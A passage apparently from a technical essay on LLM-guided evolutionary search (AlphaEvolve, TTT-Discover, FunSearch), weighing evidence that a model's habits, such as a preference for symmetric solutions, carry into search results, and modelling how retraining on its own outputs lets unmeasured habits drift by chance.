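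The evidence from mathematics is weaker. AlphaEvolve's solution to the Erdős problem is symmetric, while the better solution that TTT-Discover found is not. A preference for symmetric constructions could have kept AlphaEvolve from finding the better solution, which would fit with FunSearch often producing symmetric solutions. But AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover used different models and search methods, and TTT-Discover's function has 600 pieces while AlphaEvolve's has 95, so the preference is only one possible explanation.

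The broader claim that habits the fitness function doesn't measure pass from the model to the results at a predictable rate is still an inference from the tilted distribution. None of the studies discussed here counted how often such a habit appeared both in a sample from the prior and in the final populations of many runs. Song and colleagues found that their model's preferences among formulas differed from fitness, but they had removed almost all selection.

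Re-based training could also change unmeasured habits by chance. Suppose 10% of equally good programs include an input check, and each round trains the model to match 100 of its own successful programs. The share in such a sample typically differs from the true share by about three percentage points, and the next round starts from the new share. If nothing else affects the check, these random changes continue until either every program has it, which has a 10% chance under the theory of neutral genetic drift, or none does, which has a 90% chance. An anchored penalty pulls the share back towards the original 10%, which helps only if the original habit was acceptable.
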